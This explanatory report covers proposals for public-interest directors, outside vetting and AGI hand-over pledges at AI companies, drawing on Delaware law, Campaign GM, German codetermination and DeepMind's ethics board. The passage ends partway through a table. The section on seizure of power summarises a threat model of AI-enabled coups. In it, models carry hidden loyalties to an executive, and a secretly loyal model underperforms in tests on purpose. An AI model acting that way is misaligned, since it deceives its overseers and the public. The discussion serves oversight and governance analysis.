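# Public-interest board seats, outside vetting and pledges to hand over control of AGI: what these proposals for AI companies would involve

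## Who controls an AI company, and what the proposals would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary among companies and contracts. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A few firms, known as frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models, are trying to build AGI. If one succeeds, its leaders will be the first to decide who may use it, for what purposes and on whose orders.

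Some researchers, former directors and heads of AI companies have argued that a company developing AGI should not make decisions about it alone. Their proposals have three parts. The first would put public-interest directors on the company's board, who would represent the public rather than the owners or managers. The second would have outsiders review the company's plans for AGI, with the power to stop them. The third would have the company publicly pledge to hand over control of an AGI system under a plan that outsiders have approved. The effect of each part depends on how AI companies are controlled today.

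### How control runs in an ordinary company

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, are both Delaware corporations, as are many large American firms. In a Delaware corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Under Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders vote on directors every year, each share normally carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win.

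A company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) can give some shares more votes than others, so a person can control a company without owning most of it. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds ten shares with ten votes each, and other people hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 100 votes against 90, enough to fill every seat on the board. Lawyers use the term "voting control" for having enough votes to decide who sits on the board, whatever share of the company one owns.

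Minority shareholders can still get a seat if the charter provides for it. The charter may allow cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all their votes behind one candidate. On a nine-seat board, anyone with just over a tenth of the votes can then guarantee the election of one director. The charter may also create a separate class of stock whose holders elect their own directors. This is the safer arrangement for a public-interest director. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause, so a public-interest director elected by the ordinary shareholders can lose the seat as soon as those holders object. If a separate class elects the director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

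A board seat also doesn't give its holder a veto. A board decides by majority vote of the directors present. On a nine-member board, five directors make a quorum by default, so three votes can carry a decision and a single dissenter can't block it alone. A charter can change this too, by giving a particular director more than one vote.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully. *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory article on the State of Delaware's website, describes loyalty as acting in good faith for the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders, without regard to self-interest, and care as making informed decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. Courts generally intervene over the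 duty of care only for gross negligence. Directors must still look for the legal and ethical course that will produce the best outcome for stockholders. A director who joins the board to speak for the public owes the same duties as the other directors, and shareholders might well sue her if she voted to give away the company's most valuable asset for the public's sake.

In young technology companies, board seats mostly go to investors. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which carry special rights, and insist on board seats to protect a risky investment. The public gets no seat through this arrangement because it provides no capital. Together the investors often hold most of the votes, and through the board they influence who runs the company, its budget and whether to sell it. In one case that Fan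 and Nguyen cite, a single venture firm ended up with 60% of a start-up and the founder with 3%.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

AI companies have tried to become less bound to shareholders' interests by organising as public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. A director can thus delay a profitable product for safety reasons and cite the charter in defence.

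The law gives much less help to anyone who wants to force a director to do so. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so members of the public cannot sue as beneficiaries when a company neglects its purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion of stock, and a stock exchange listing would cut it to $2 million. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

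A campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans has criticised this weakness most strongly. In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) called a PBC's obligation to its purpose "toothless" and said that no reported case had ever enforced one, more than a decade after Delaware passed the law. The signatories were advocates in the dispute, but one of them, Michael Dorff, is a law professor who has written a book on PBCs, and the statute's text supports their account of who can sue. The campaign's first letter, from April (Not For Private Gain, 2025), argued that the shareholders who can sue also have the most to gain from giving more weight to profit.

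A nonprofit parent adds two things that a PBC lacks: directors who owe their duty to a charitable purpose, and a state attorney general, answerable to voters, who can enforce that duty. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) therefore described OpenAI as a set of entities that exist to advance a charity's purposes, and thought the press had focused too much on its chief executive and too little on the nonprofit.

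How much the parent adds depends on what it controls. Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business through an entity it wholly owned, and the operating agreement ranked the mission above profit. A parent that only elects a PBC's directors has less direct control over decisions. Those directors must balance the same three interests as any other PBC directors, and if the parent dismisses them for favouring profit, their successors will have the same duty and may make the same choice. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the attorneys general have authority over the nonprofit's board but not over the PBC's. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, questioned how the nonprofit's purpose would continue to control the subsidiary if the nonprofit only appoints people and decides whether to go public. OpenAI's nonprofit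 now has sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, one of the commitments Delaware's attorney general secured, according to Delaware News (2025).

A company can choose to close part of this gap. Not For Private Gain asked that OpenAI's new charter give the mission priority over every other interest, that the nonprofit be able to dismiss executives as well as directors, and that nobody be able to dilute those powers or remove them by amendment. Delaware law allows such terms but does not supply them by default.

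### Three separate proposals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, made the best-known call for public-interest directors. He told the Guardian in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI companies need "an inclusive set of people on the board" who can see what is going on inside (Milmo, 2023, *'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert*). He wanted these directors in addition to regulators, since people inside a company can act in ways that a regulator cannot.

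Bengio's *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure*, a Financial Times article about the same events, gives his reasons for the call. He distrusted each of the obvious owners. He argued that profit-driven companies neglect harm to society, as oil and gas firms did with the climate, and that nonprofits give in to their investors, as he thought OpenAI's had. A government that took over the laboratories might use AI for authoritarian ends or for war. He concluded that national regulators, civil society, independent academics and the international community should share oversight. Board seats are one part of that design, and in the interview he asked for visibility and independence, neither of which amounts to a veto.

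Outside vetting doesn't require a board seat. It can be binding, meaning the company can't go ahead if the reviewers refuse, or advisory, meaning the company may ignore their findings. Altman has supported something close to binding vetting. At the 2023 Bloomberg Technology Summit, he said that developers training models above a high capability threshold should have to go through a certification process with external audits and safety tests.

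A reviewer's power to refuse can come from legislation, the company's charter or a contract. A charter can grant it because Delaware's rule that the board manages the business applies "except as may be otherwise provided" by statute or charter. Recent events in Delaware have made contracts a safer source. Moelis, an investment bank, signed an agreement with its founder just before its stock market listing that restricted what the board could do without his consent. Nearly nine years later a shareholder sued, and the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, sided with the shareholder. The legislature responded with an amendment, in force since August 2024, that lets a company make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite the board's general authority, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court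 reversed the Chancery ruling, holding that the disputed terms were at most voidable and that the shareholder had waited too long to challenge them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026).

The amendment applies to contracts with "current or prospective stockholders", so it does not cover an AI vetting agreement with a university panel or government safety institute that owns no stock. A company that wanted to give such a body a contractual veto would have a stronger legal position if it also issued the body a share or put the veto in its charter.

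As a halfway measure, Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Under Delaware's present rules, such a committee consists of directors and can exercise the board's full powers over most matters if the board delegates them. The requirement would give safety a permanent place in the company's decisions, but the committee's members would still be directors chosen by shareholders in the usual way.

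A company can announce a pledge to hand over control without adding a board seat or an outside reviewer. To have any effect, the pledge must name a trigger (the event or finding that starts the hand-over) and a recipient (the body that would receive control), and somebody must be able to compel the company to perform. Most outsiders would have little legal basis to sue over a statement on a website. A clause in a PBC's charter gives large shareholders a claim, but they may be the people least likely to want a hand-over. If the promise forms part of a nonprofit's charitable purpose, an attorney general could enforce it. Choosing the recipient is harder, and people who favour a pledge disagree about who it should be.

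A company could adopt any one of these proposals alone, but each would have an obvious weakness. A public-interest director might learn that a new model has reached AGI and then be outvoted on what to do with it. A reviewer with a veto sees only what the company submits. A company that has pledged to hand over control of AGI can decide for itself that the trigger has not occurred. The proposals would work better together, for instance if the reviewer rather than the company decided whether the trigger had occurred, and a director had the right to report to the reviewer.

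### The argument from seizure of power

Most companies manage without these measures. The case for treating AI developers differently rests on a claim about power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this claim at length. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

The argument begins with the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. Companies have a similar check. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check,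 because leaders would no longer depend on those people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three ways in which this could put a small group in power:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. A head of state might insist that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis the military might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do with an illegal one.
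- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive instructs the company's AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. That generation passes it on to its successors, until systems with the same allegiance are at work in the government and the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep for themselves AI that far exceeds human experts in hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

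The second and third of these could begin inside a company, so its internal arrangements matter even to people who never deal with it. A hidden loyalty is easiest to insert when AI systems do most of the research and few employees are left to notice. The public might not know how capable the internal models were, since a secretly loyal model could underperform on purpose in tests. A coup may not need a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from stepping in.

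This argument is a forecast. It assumes AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it, and two of the three routes also assume that governments and armies adopt such AI on a large scale. The evidence consists of scenarios, past coups and demonstrations that developers can train present-day models to hide their aims. Forethought acknowledges that detection methods will improve too, and that armies will be cautious. Still, the argument applies even if AI stays under human control, because it requires only AI that does what its owner wants, which is what every developer is trying to build.

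Forethought's recommendations to developers cover much more than the board. It says developers should write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern how their models behave and into their contracts with governments. Several independent groups should test whether the models follow those rules. Auditors should check the models for secret loyalties, with access to their internals and training data and ideally to the training code and its history of changes. Security measures should protect against even the company's most senior executives, for example by dividing development among separate teams and taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. Developers should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and should share powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that no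 small group has sole access to them.

The paper's proposals for spreading authority include "strong, independent boards with oversight authority", continued influence for employees even once AI could replace them, and contracts that let governments veto especially dangerous projects. Under these proposals, if a company withheld a powerful capability for strategy or persuasion, the board would be among the parties with the same access to it as the executives. The company's AI systems would also refuse to help executives undermine the board's ability to oversee them.

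These measures could conflict with a hand-over, because Forethought wants to divide control among many bodies. It warns that a single centralised AI project would raise the risk of a coup, although it grants that centralisation could ease the race between developers and improve security. A pledge that moved control of AGI from one company to one government office might therefore only change who could misuse it. Forethought also concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It still expects them to help, because some would be hard for one party to remove and many would-be plotters act only when an opportunity arises.

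Asked at the 2023 summit whether the world should trust him, Altman said it should not, and that "no one person should be trusted here", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He said that governance of the technology belonged to humanity as a whole and that people should not trust one company with it either. As reassurance, he mentioned that he had no shares with extra votes and that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and he was back as chief executive five days later.

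### Whether a board is the right place for such power

The first objection to these proposals is that boards exist to run firms and were never meant to hold political power. Delaware law requires directors to be loyal to the corporation and careful with its affairs. It does not require them to be fair to people outside the corporation, and those people do not vote for them. Directors are also poorly placed to catch a chief executive who intends to deceive them. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. That protection makes sense for reports on sales or engineering, but it is much less reassuring for a report on a model that those officers control and could instruct to hide what it can do.

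Supporters have a partial answer. A charter can rewrite most of the default rules, and Bengio wanted regulators alongside the new directors and did not expect a board to be enough on its own. But this shows only that a company could design a stronger board, not that directors who represent the public would use their power against the people who run the company. That is an empirical question, and car makers, German industrial firms and several AI developers have tested versions of it.

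## Public and employee directors at General Motors and in Germany

In 1970 activists asked the shareholders of General Motors (GM), then the world's largest manufacturer, to add three representatives of the public to its board. Four young lawyers ran the effort, known as Campaign GM, for a Washington nonprofit that owned twelve GM shares. *The Public-Interest Proxy Contest* (Schwartz, 1971) is an account by the campaign's counsel, who warns readers that he may be biased.

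The activists proposed a bylaw change to add three board seats, rather than trying to unseat any existing director. If it passed, they meant to nominate Betty Furness, who had advised President Johnson on consumer affairs, René Dubos, a professor of environmental biomedicine, and Channing Phillips, a minister and community leader in Washington. A second proposal would have set up a committee of 15 to 25 people for one year to examine GM's record on pollution, safety and transport, and to suggest how the company could bring more people into its decisions. GM, the car workers' union and the campaign would each have named one of the three people who picked the members. The committee would have reported to the shareholders, not the board.

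The campaign did not have the nearly $100,000 it would have cost to mail one letter to every GM shareholder, so it needed GM to print the proposals in the voting papers it sent out before its annual meeting. GM objected, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates such votes, concluded that the company had to include both. GM then campaigned against them. It sent shareholders a 21-page booklet defending its record, bought advertisements in about 150 newspapers and telephoned its larger investors.

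The meeting that May lasted six and a half hours, most of it spent on the campaign's issues. The proposal for three new seats won 2.44% of the votes, and the proposal for the committee won 2.73%. Small shareholders were somewhat more supportive, as 6.22% of the shareholders who voted backed the new seats and 7.19% backed the committee. The rules of the time let GM exclude a proposal from its ballot for three years if it had won less than 3%, and the activists returned in 1971 with different proposals. One would have added three directors nominated by employees, consumers and dealers, according to The Harvard Crimson. It drew 2.5 million votes, fewer than half as many as the 1970 version. The Harvard Crimson's *Shareholders Reject Campaign GM, Also Defeat South Africa Proposal* reported that another proposal, to let shareholders nominate candidates by petition, got 1.3% of the total.

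Schwartz admits that the method looks paradoxical, because it asks the people who receive a company's profits to make it repair the damage done in earning them. He also noticed that institutions which claimed to share the campaign's aims tended to accept management's word that it was already pursuing them. Harvard University owned about 287,000 GM shares. In 1970 its governing body voted with management and rejected the idea of public representatives because directors "should not be considered as representing special interests or groups", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Votes Proxy Favoring GM Management*. This objection has some legal basis, since every director owes loyalty to the whole company.

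### What GM conceded, and what Leon Sullivan achieved

After winning the vote, GM made a partial concession by forming a "public policy committee" to examine every part of its operations related to national problems. Time's *Autos* reported that the committee consisted of five existing directors, led by the chairman of a large bank. It resembled the committee the activists had asked for, except that outsiders neither chose its members nor sat on it.

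GM's second concession was to bring Leon Sullivan onto its 23-member board in January 1971. At the 1970 meeting a shareholder had asked why GM had no black directors, and the chairman, James Roche, had replied "Because none have been elected", according to Time's *EXECUTIVES*. Sullivan, the pastor of a large church in Philadelphia, had organised boycotts that forced scores of the city's businesses to hire more black workers. He said on accepting that he would soon resign if black people did not make large and measurable gains in working for GM and dealing with it.

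Time's *DIRECTORS* reviewed the results five years later. By Sullivan's account, GM was buying at most $2 million a year in parts and supplies from black manufacturers when he joined, and the figure for 1976 might reach $50 million. The company had opened an account at each of the country's 84 black-owned banks, placed $2.5 billion of its building insurance with black underwriters and raised its advertising in black publications from 66,000 lines a year to 1.3 million. Employment changed much less. Sullivan claimed that GM had put more than 5,000 black people into white-collar jobs, but their share of those jobs was 7%, the same as in 1973, and their share of blue-collar jobs had not risen since 1972. He had called for hundreds of new black dealerships, but GM had 33 among its 12,000 dealers, 21 more than when he arrived. Sullivan called that "a pittance", though a slump in car sales in 1974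 and 1975 partly explains the small increase.

It is also unclear how much of the progress was Sullivan's doing. Time noted, and Sullivan conceded, that GM's board had begun to change its attitude before he joined. He set numerical targets and met about a dozen senior staff at least twice a year to press them on progress. This worked best where agreeing required little of GM.

At his first shareholders' meeting, Sullivan called for GM to leave South Africa, where it had factories, because of apartheid. It was highly unusual for a director to speak against the board's majority, and the other directors never agreed with him. The Harvard Crimson records that by 1975 he had not persuaded a single company to withdraw. In 1977 he turned to a public code of conduct for firms operating in South Africa, which called for desegregated workplaces and equal pay. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's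 *Sullivan Principles* lists GM among the first twelve signatories and counts 125 companies by 1987. Congress wrote the principles into its Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986. Sullivan eventually decided that they put too little pressure on the South African government and called for a boycott.

Sullivan was an unusually forceful director with a following of his own, so his record probably shows close to the most that one person can do from such a seat. He could make small changes to how GM spent money but could not get it to give up a business. Holding back an AGI system, or handing it over, would be much more like leaving South Africa than opening bank accounts.

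### Christopher Stone's public directors

Before Campaign GM, William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the late 1930s and later joined the Supreme Court, had suggested paid public directors for major corporations. Schwartz thought the idea worth reviving but warned that directors without a working staff would be of little value. He pointed to the Penn Central Railroad, whose directors had not probed seriously before it went bankrupt in 1970, and inferred that they had not known enough to ask the right questions.

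Christopher Stone, a law professor, proposed a full design to address this problem in his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. Hirschtick (1976) summarizes its argument in *Stone*, a review of the book. Stone thought that fines and lawsuits often fail to change how companies behave because they punish the corporation as a whole. The harmful decision usually starts in a unit far below the top, which has its own measure of success. Its managers may keep bad news to themselves to protect their superiors or avoid displeasing them, and courts have often let senior people plead ignorance.

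On this account, a lone outsider on the board is unlikely to achieve much, because she learns only what the managers choose to send up, after they have filtered it several times. Stone therefore wanted to change the board and the information it receives at the same time. He would have removed executives from the board, put its specific functions in writing and given directors a staff.

The largest companies would also have had to seat "general public directors". Their main features were:

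- **Appointment.** A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint them, so that neither managers nor shareholders could choose them.
- **Number.** The company's sales or assets would determine how many it had to take. Stone's threshold covered 262 companies on the 1973 Fortune lists.
- **Time and staff.** They would work half-time, with assistants.
- **Work.** They would have nine main functions, among them checking that the company obeyed the law and running a hotline for employees who wanted to report a problem.

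Stone also proposed "special public directors" for companies that had repeatedly broken the law, or whose industry had a serious problem, such as the health of asbestos workers. Courts or agencies would appoint these directors to work on that problem alone. He compared them with the provisional directors whom courts could already appoint to break a deadlock on a board.

Hirschtick found the plan persuasive but thought it asked too much of the general public directors. Stone recognized this difficulty too, but argued that the system would be justified even if the directors only reminded a company of its obligations to society. That is a modest benefit for a new federal agency, which Congress never created. For an AI developer, the special director may be a more useful model, because someone assigned a single subject, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, could learn it well enough to notice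 when a report left something out.

### The president's directors at Comsat

The United States had already tried government-appointed directors at the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which Congress set up in 1962 as a privately owned firm to run satellite communications. The act, which JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* reproduces, had the president appoint three of the company's directors with the Senate's consent. Shareholders elected the other twelve, and telephone companies and other carriers that owned Comsat stock chose six of those.

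The three were too few to outvote the other directors. The act gave them no staff and no duty different from that of the other directors, and it did not require them to report to the president or Congress. They had none of the things that Schwartz and Stone thought an outside director needs. The choice of people was another weakness. In April 1975 the White House announced two nominees for Comsat's board (The White House, 1975). They were George Meany, the head of the country's main trade union federation, and Frederic Donner, a former chairman and chief executive of General Motors, whom the president was reappointing. Donner may have been a capable director, but he was representing the public after running the company that Campaign GM had tried to open up.

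### How codetermination works in Germany

Germany has gone much further than GM or Comsat. Its law gives employees seats on the boards of thousands of companies under a system called codetermination. German stock corporations have two boards. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board, where the employees' representatives sit, appoints and oversees the managers and must approve certain major transactions.

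In Germany, employee representatives' share of supervisory board seats depends mainly on the size of the workforce. A company with more than 500 employees must generally give them a third of the seats, and one with more than 2,000 must give them half. A company with more than 20,000 employees has a board of 20, so ten members represent the workforce, including three nominated by trade unions.

Employees hold half the seats, but shareholders have more power. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority. If no candidate gets that, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair. If two votes on the same question end in ties, the chair gets an extra vote. Suppose that all ten employee members of a 20-person board oppose closing a factory and all ten shareholder members favour it. The board ties twice, the chair votes again and the closure goes through. Employers challenged the 1976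 act that created this system, and in 1979 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it, partly because the chair's extra vote left the final decision with the owners.

Coal and steel companies follow an older and stronger rule from 1951. Their boards also have equal numbers of shareholder and employee representatives, but instead of a casting vote they have a neutral member whom both sides must accept. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to giving an independent outsider real power, because the neutral member decides whenever the sides split evenly.

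### What employee seats changed

Companies with employee directors differ from others in size, age and industry, so simply comparing them reveals little about the effect of the seats. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) addressed this problem in *Labor in the Boardroom* by using a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats, unless a family owned the company. A reform then ended the requirement for newly registered corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Two similar companies registered a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

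The economists compared companies registered shortly before the reform with those registered shortly after it. The two groups might have differed for some other reason, such as the state of the economy when they started, so the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed at that date.

They found no effect on wages. Workers did not get a larger share of the company's income either, and their pay did not follow its profits more closely. The study also found no sign that owners invested less. A common theory predicts that they will once workers have power on the board, because workers could claim part of the return after the owners have spent the money. The 2019 working paper put the increase in fixed assets such as buildings and machines at roughly 40 to 50%, which is surprisingly large for a minority of the seats. The published article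 says only that shared governance "if anything" increased investment, so the safer reading is that the seats did not reduce it.

Evidence from the Nordic countries mostly agrees. In *Voice at Work*, Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Workers were no less likely to quit afterwards, and job quality improved slightly at most. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives helped workers and employers share information but added little to workers' power. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian companies with worker directors paid more and offered steadier earnings. Most of the difference disappeared once they accounted for company size and how many workers belonged to unions.

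*Capital, Labor and the Firm*, an earlier study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004), is less favourable. It found that German companies where employees held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they held a third. Both findings could be true, because the 1994 reform involved a smaller share of seats. But the companies with half employee representation are also much bigger, so this comparison can't separate the effect of employee representation from that of company size as cleanly as the reform does.

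In a 2022 review, *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer concluded that codetermination had zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. For the AI proposals, this means companies can seat outsiders without ruining the business, but perhaps only because the seats leave the owners in charge. Findings on wages and investment also don't show how a board would treat a danger to people outside the company.

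### Four ways to choose the directors

Yoshua Bengio called for more inclusive boards at AI companies but left open who should pick the new members. If the government appoints them, voters can punish a bad choice, at least in principle. But a president can easily hand the seats to familiar names, as happened at Comsat. At a company close to AGI, the greater danger is that a head of state who appoints directors also gains people inside the company. Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups treats heads of state as possible plotters. Senate consent and fixed terms would reduce this risk, but they offer less protection when one party controls both the presidency and the Senate.

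The result of electing directors depends on who votes. GM's shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the public seats. Employees know the company from the inside, and they can elect directors whom shareholders can't dismiss, as they do in Germany. But employees also depend on the company for their pay, and many at AI developers own stock. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, and directors they had elected would probably have done the same.

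Selection by lot would avoid both patronage and campaigning. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argue for using assemblies of randomly selected citizens to help govern AI. They cite close to 600 earlier uses of random selection that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, documented over 20 years. For example, Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums. Landemore and her colleagues do not specify who would design and run an assembly on AI, and whoever does so can influence the result by choosing the questions and the experts.

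*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) offers a more detailed plan with the same difficulty. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values and rules an AI model should follow. Developers would have to train their models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. Council members would first get three months of briefings, but experts from government and industry would compile the material, and AI companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions. Developers willing to give up federal contracts could also ignore the council.

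Neither plan puts citizens on a company's board, where random selection would probably work less well. A hundred people can reflect a country's variety, but two or three picked at random may all share a view or lack the confidence to challenge a chief executive. They would also take on a director's legal duties, including loyalty to a company they did not choose to join.

The last method, which Anthropic uses, is an independent trust whose trustees have no money at stake and elect some of the directors. Trustees can take time to find qualified people and don't have to face an election, but without elections, outsiders can't easily remove trustees who do the job badly. The company usually chooses the first trustees and writes the terms of the trust. If the trustees then pick their own successors, the founders' choice can last for decades.

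These methods could be combined. For instance, a government agency might pick from a list drawn up by universities and civil society groups, so that no single body controlled the choice. The coal and steel boards have a simple version of this, since both sides must accept the neutral member.

### What a minority seat can do

Directors in a minority have access that outsiders lack, whoever chooses them. Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. In Germany, any member of the supervisory board can ask the managers to report to the full board on the company's affairs, and can call a meeting if the chair refuses to. A director can also make colleagues argue a decision through and have her objection written into the minutes, which makes it harder for those colleagues to claim later that nobody warned them.

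A minority director generally can't share what she finds with the public, because she owes the company confidentiality. Sullivan's speech against GM's presence in South Africa concerned a policy that was already public, but a director who disclosed the results of a secret AI test would be in a much weaker legal position. The majority can also move sensitive business to a committee she doesn't sit on.

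A director's loyalty to the group that chose her can also conflict with her duty to the company. The law firm Honigman describes a Michigan case in which the United Auto Workers union invested in a broadcasting company and designated two of its directors, whom a plaintiff accused of breaching their duty to the company. The firm advises such directors to be candid about whom they represent. Where the conflict is acute, it suggests leaving the decision to board members who have no stake in it. A director appointed solely to represent the public on AGI might therefore face pressure not to vote on it.

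A few seats can still decide a vote if the rest of the board splits evenly, as on a coal or steel board, but not if a majority is united against them. Small independent blocs, such as the three seats once planned for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could therefore be of some use.

Even a majority of seats may not help if the directors don't know what is going on. Employees' representatives hold ten of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which owns a fifth of the voting shares, appoints two more members. Together they outnumber the other shareholders' representatives. Yet the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The deception became public after researchers in the United States tested some of the cars on the road and found that they emitted far more pollution than in the laboratory.

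## DeepMind's attempt to put AGI under an independent board

For several years the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried to create a board on which outsiders could hold the deciding votes over AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. The founders wanted Google's money and computing power but did not want Google alone to control what they built. Their negotiations with Google ended in April 2021 without an independent board.

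Most of what outsiders know comes from two journalists. Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's 1843 magazine, *DeepMind and Google*, drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Sebastian Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. His account is therefore better informed about what the founders wanted, but it may lean towards Hassabis's view. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the main documents.

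### The agreement behind the 2014 sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, and he did not have to sell. By Hodson's account, DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. This put the founders in a strong position to ask for conditions.

One condition was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and Google could not take over the technology on its own. Senior London barristers drafted the contract, which gave the board "solid legal backing". These details all come from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. A second unnamed source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed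 questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

If the account is right, Google agreed in advance to hand over control to the Ethics Board once AGI was created. But the public account leaves out who would decide that a system counted as AGI. If DeepMind's managers decided, they could trigger the hand-over early or put it off indefinitely. With the founders on the board, the hand-over might also have moved control from Google to three of its own employees, which would have protected DeepMind from Google but done little to protect the public if DeepMind acted badly.

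A parent company may also be able to escape a contract with its subsidiary by replacing the subsidiary's directors. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and English company law lets a simple majority of shareholders remove a director. Google could in principle have replaced the directors who would decide whether DeepMind sued it, and the new directors could have agreed to change the contract. The founders could have guarded against this by also signing in their own names, or by giving the Ethics Board its own right to go to court. Without the contract's text, outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

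### The safety board's only known meeting

A board meant to oversee the safety of DeepMind's work met in August 2015, and no later meeting is known. Walter Isaacson writes in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that the meeting took place at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Those present included Hassabis, Google co-founder Larry Page, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away believing Google did not intend to limit its own power.

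That December, Musk and Hoffman, two of the people who were supposed to give DeepMind independent advice, were among the backers of OpenAI, a new rival whose founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of everyone. Google could hardly keep showing DeepMind's most sensitive research to people who were helping a competitor, and other laboratories would have had the same difficulty.

The choice of members contributed to this failure. In 2015, people who knew enough about AGI to question Hassabis and were rich or prominent enough for Google to listen to them were often also the most likely to start or fund an AI company. DeepMind could have reduced the risk by barring members from investing in rivals during their terms and for some time afterwards. That rule would have left fewer candidates, and it would not have addressed Musk's complaint that Google meant to keep its power.

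It is unclear how this board related to the Ethics Board in the 2014 contract. In 2019, more than three years after the meeting at SpaceX, Hodson described the Ethics Board as still existing, with the founders still on it. The two boards may have been separate, or the same board with different members.

### What three independent directors could have decided

The founders' next plan, according to Mallaby, was a "3-3-3" board with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and independent directors. If each director has one vote, all nine attend, and five votes carry a decision, no group can win alone, but any two can outvote the third.

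| How the groups vote | Result | Whose votes settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and Alphabet disagree, and the independents vote together | 6 to 3 | The independents' |
| DeepMind and Alphabet disagree, and the independents split two to one | 5 to 4 | The two independents who agree |
| DeepMind and Alphabet agree, and the independents object | 6 to 3 | DeepMind's and Alphabet's |
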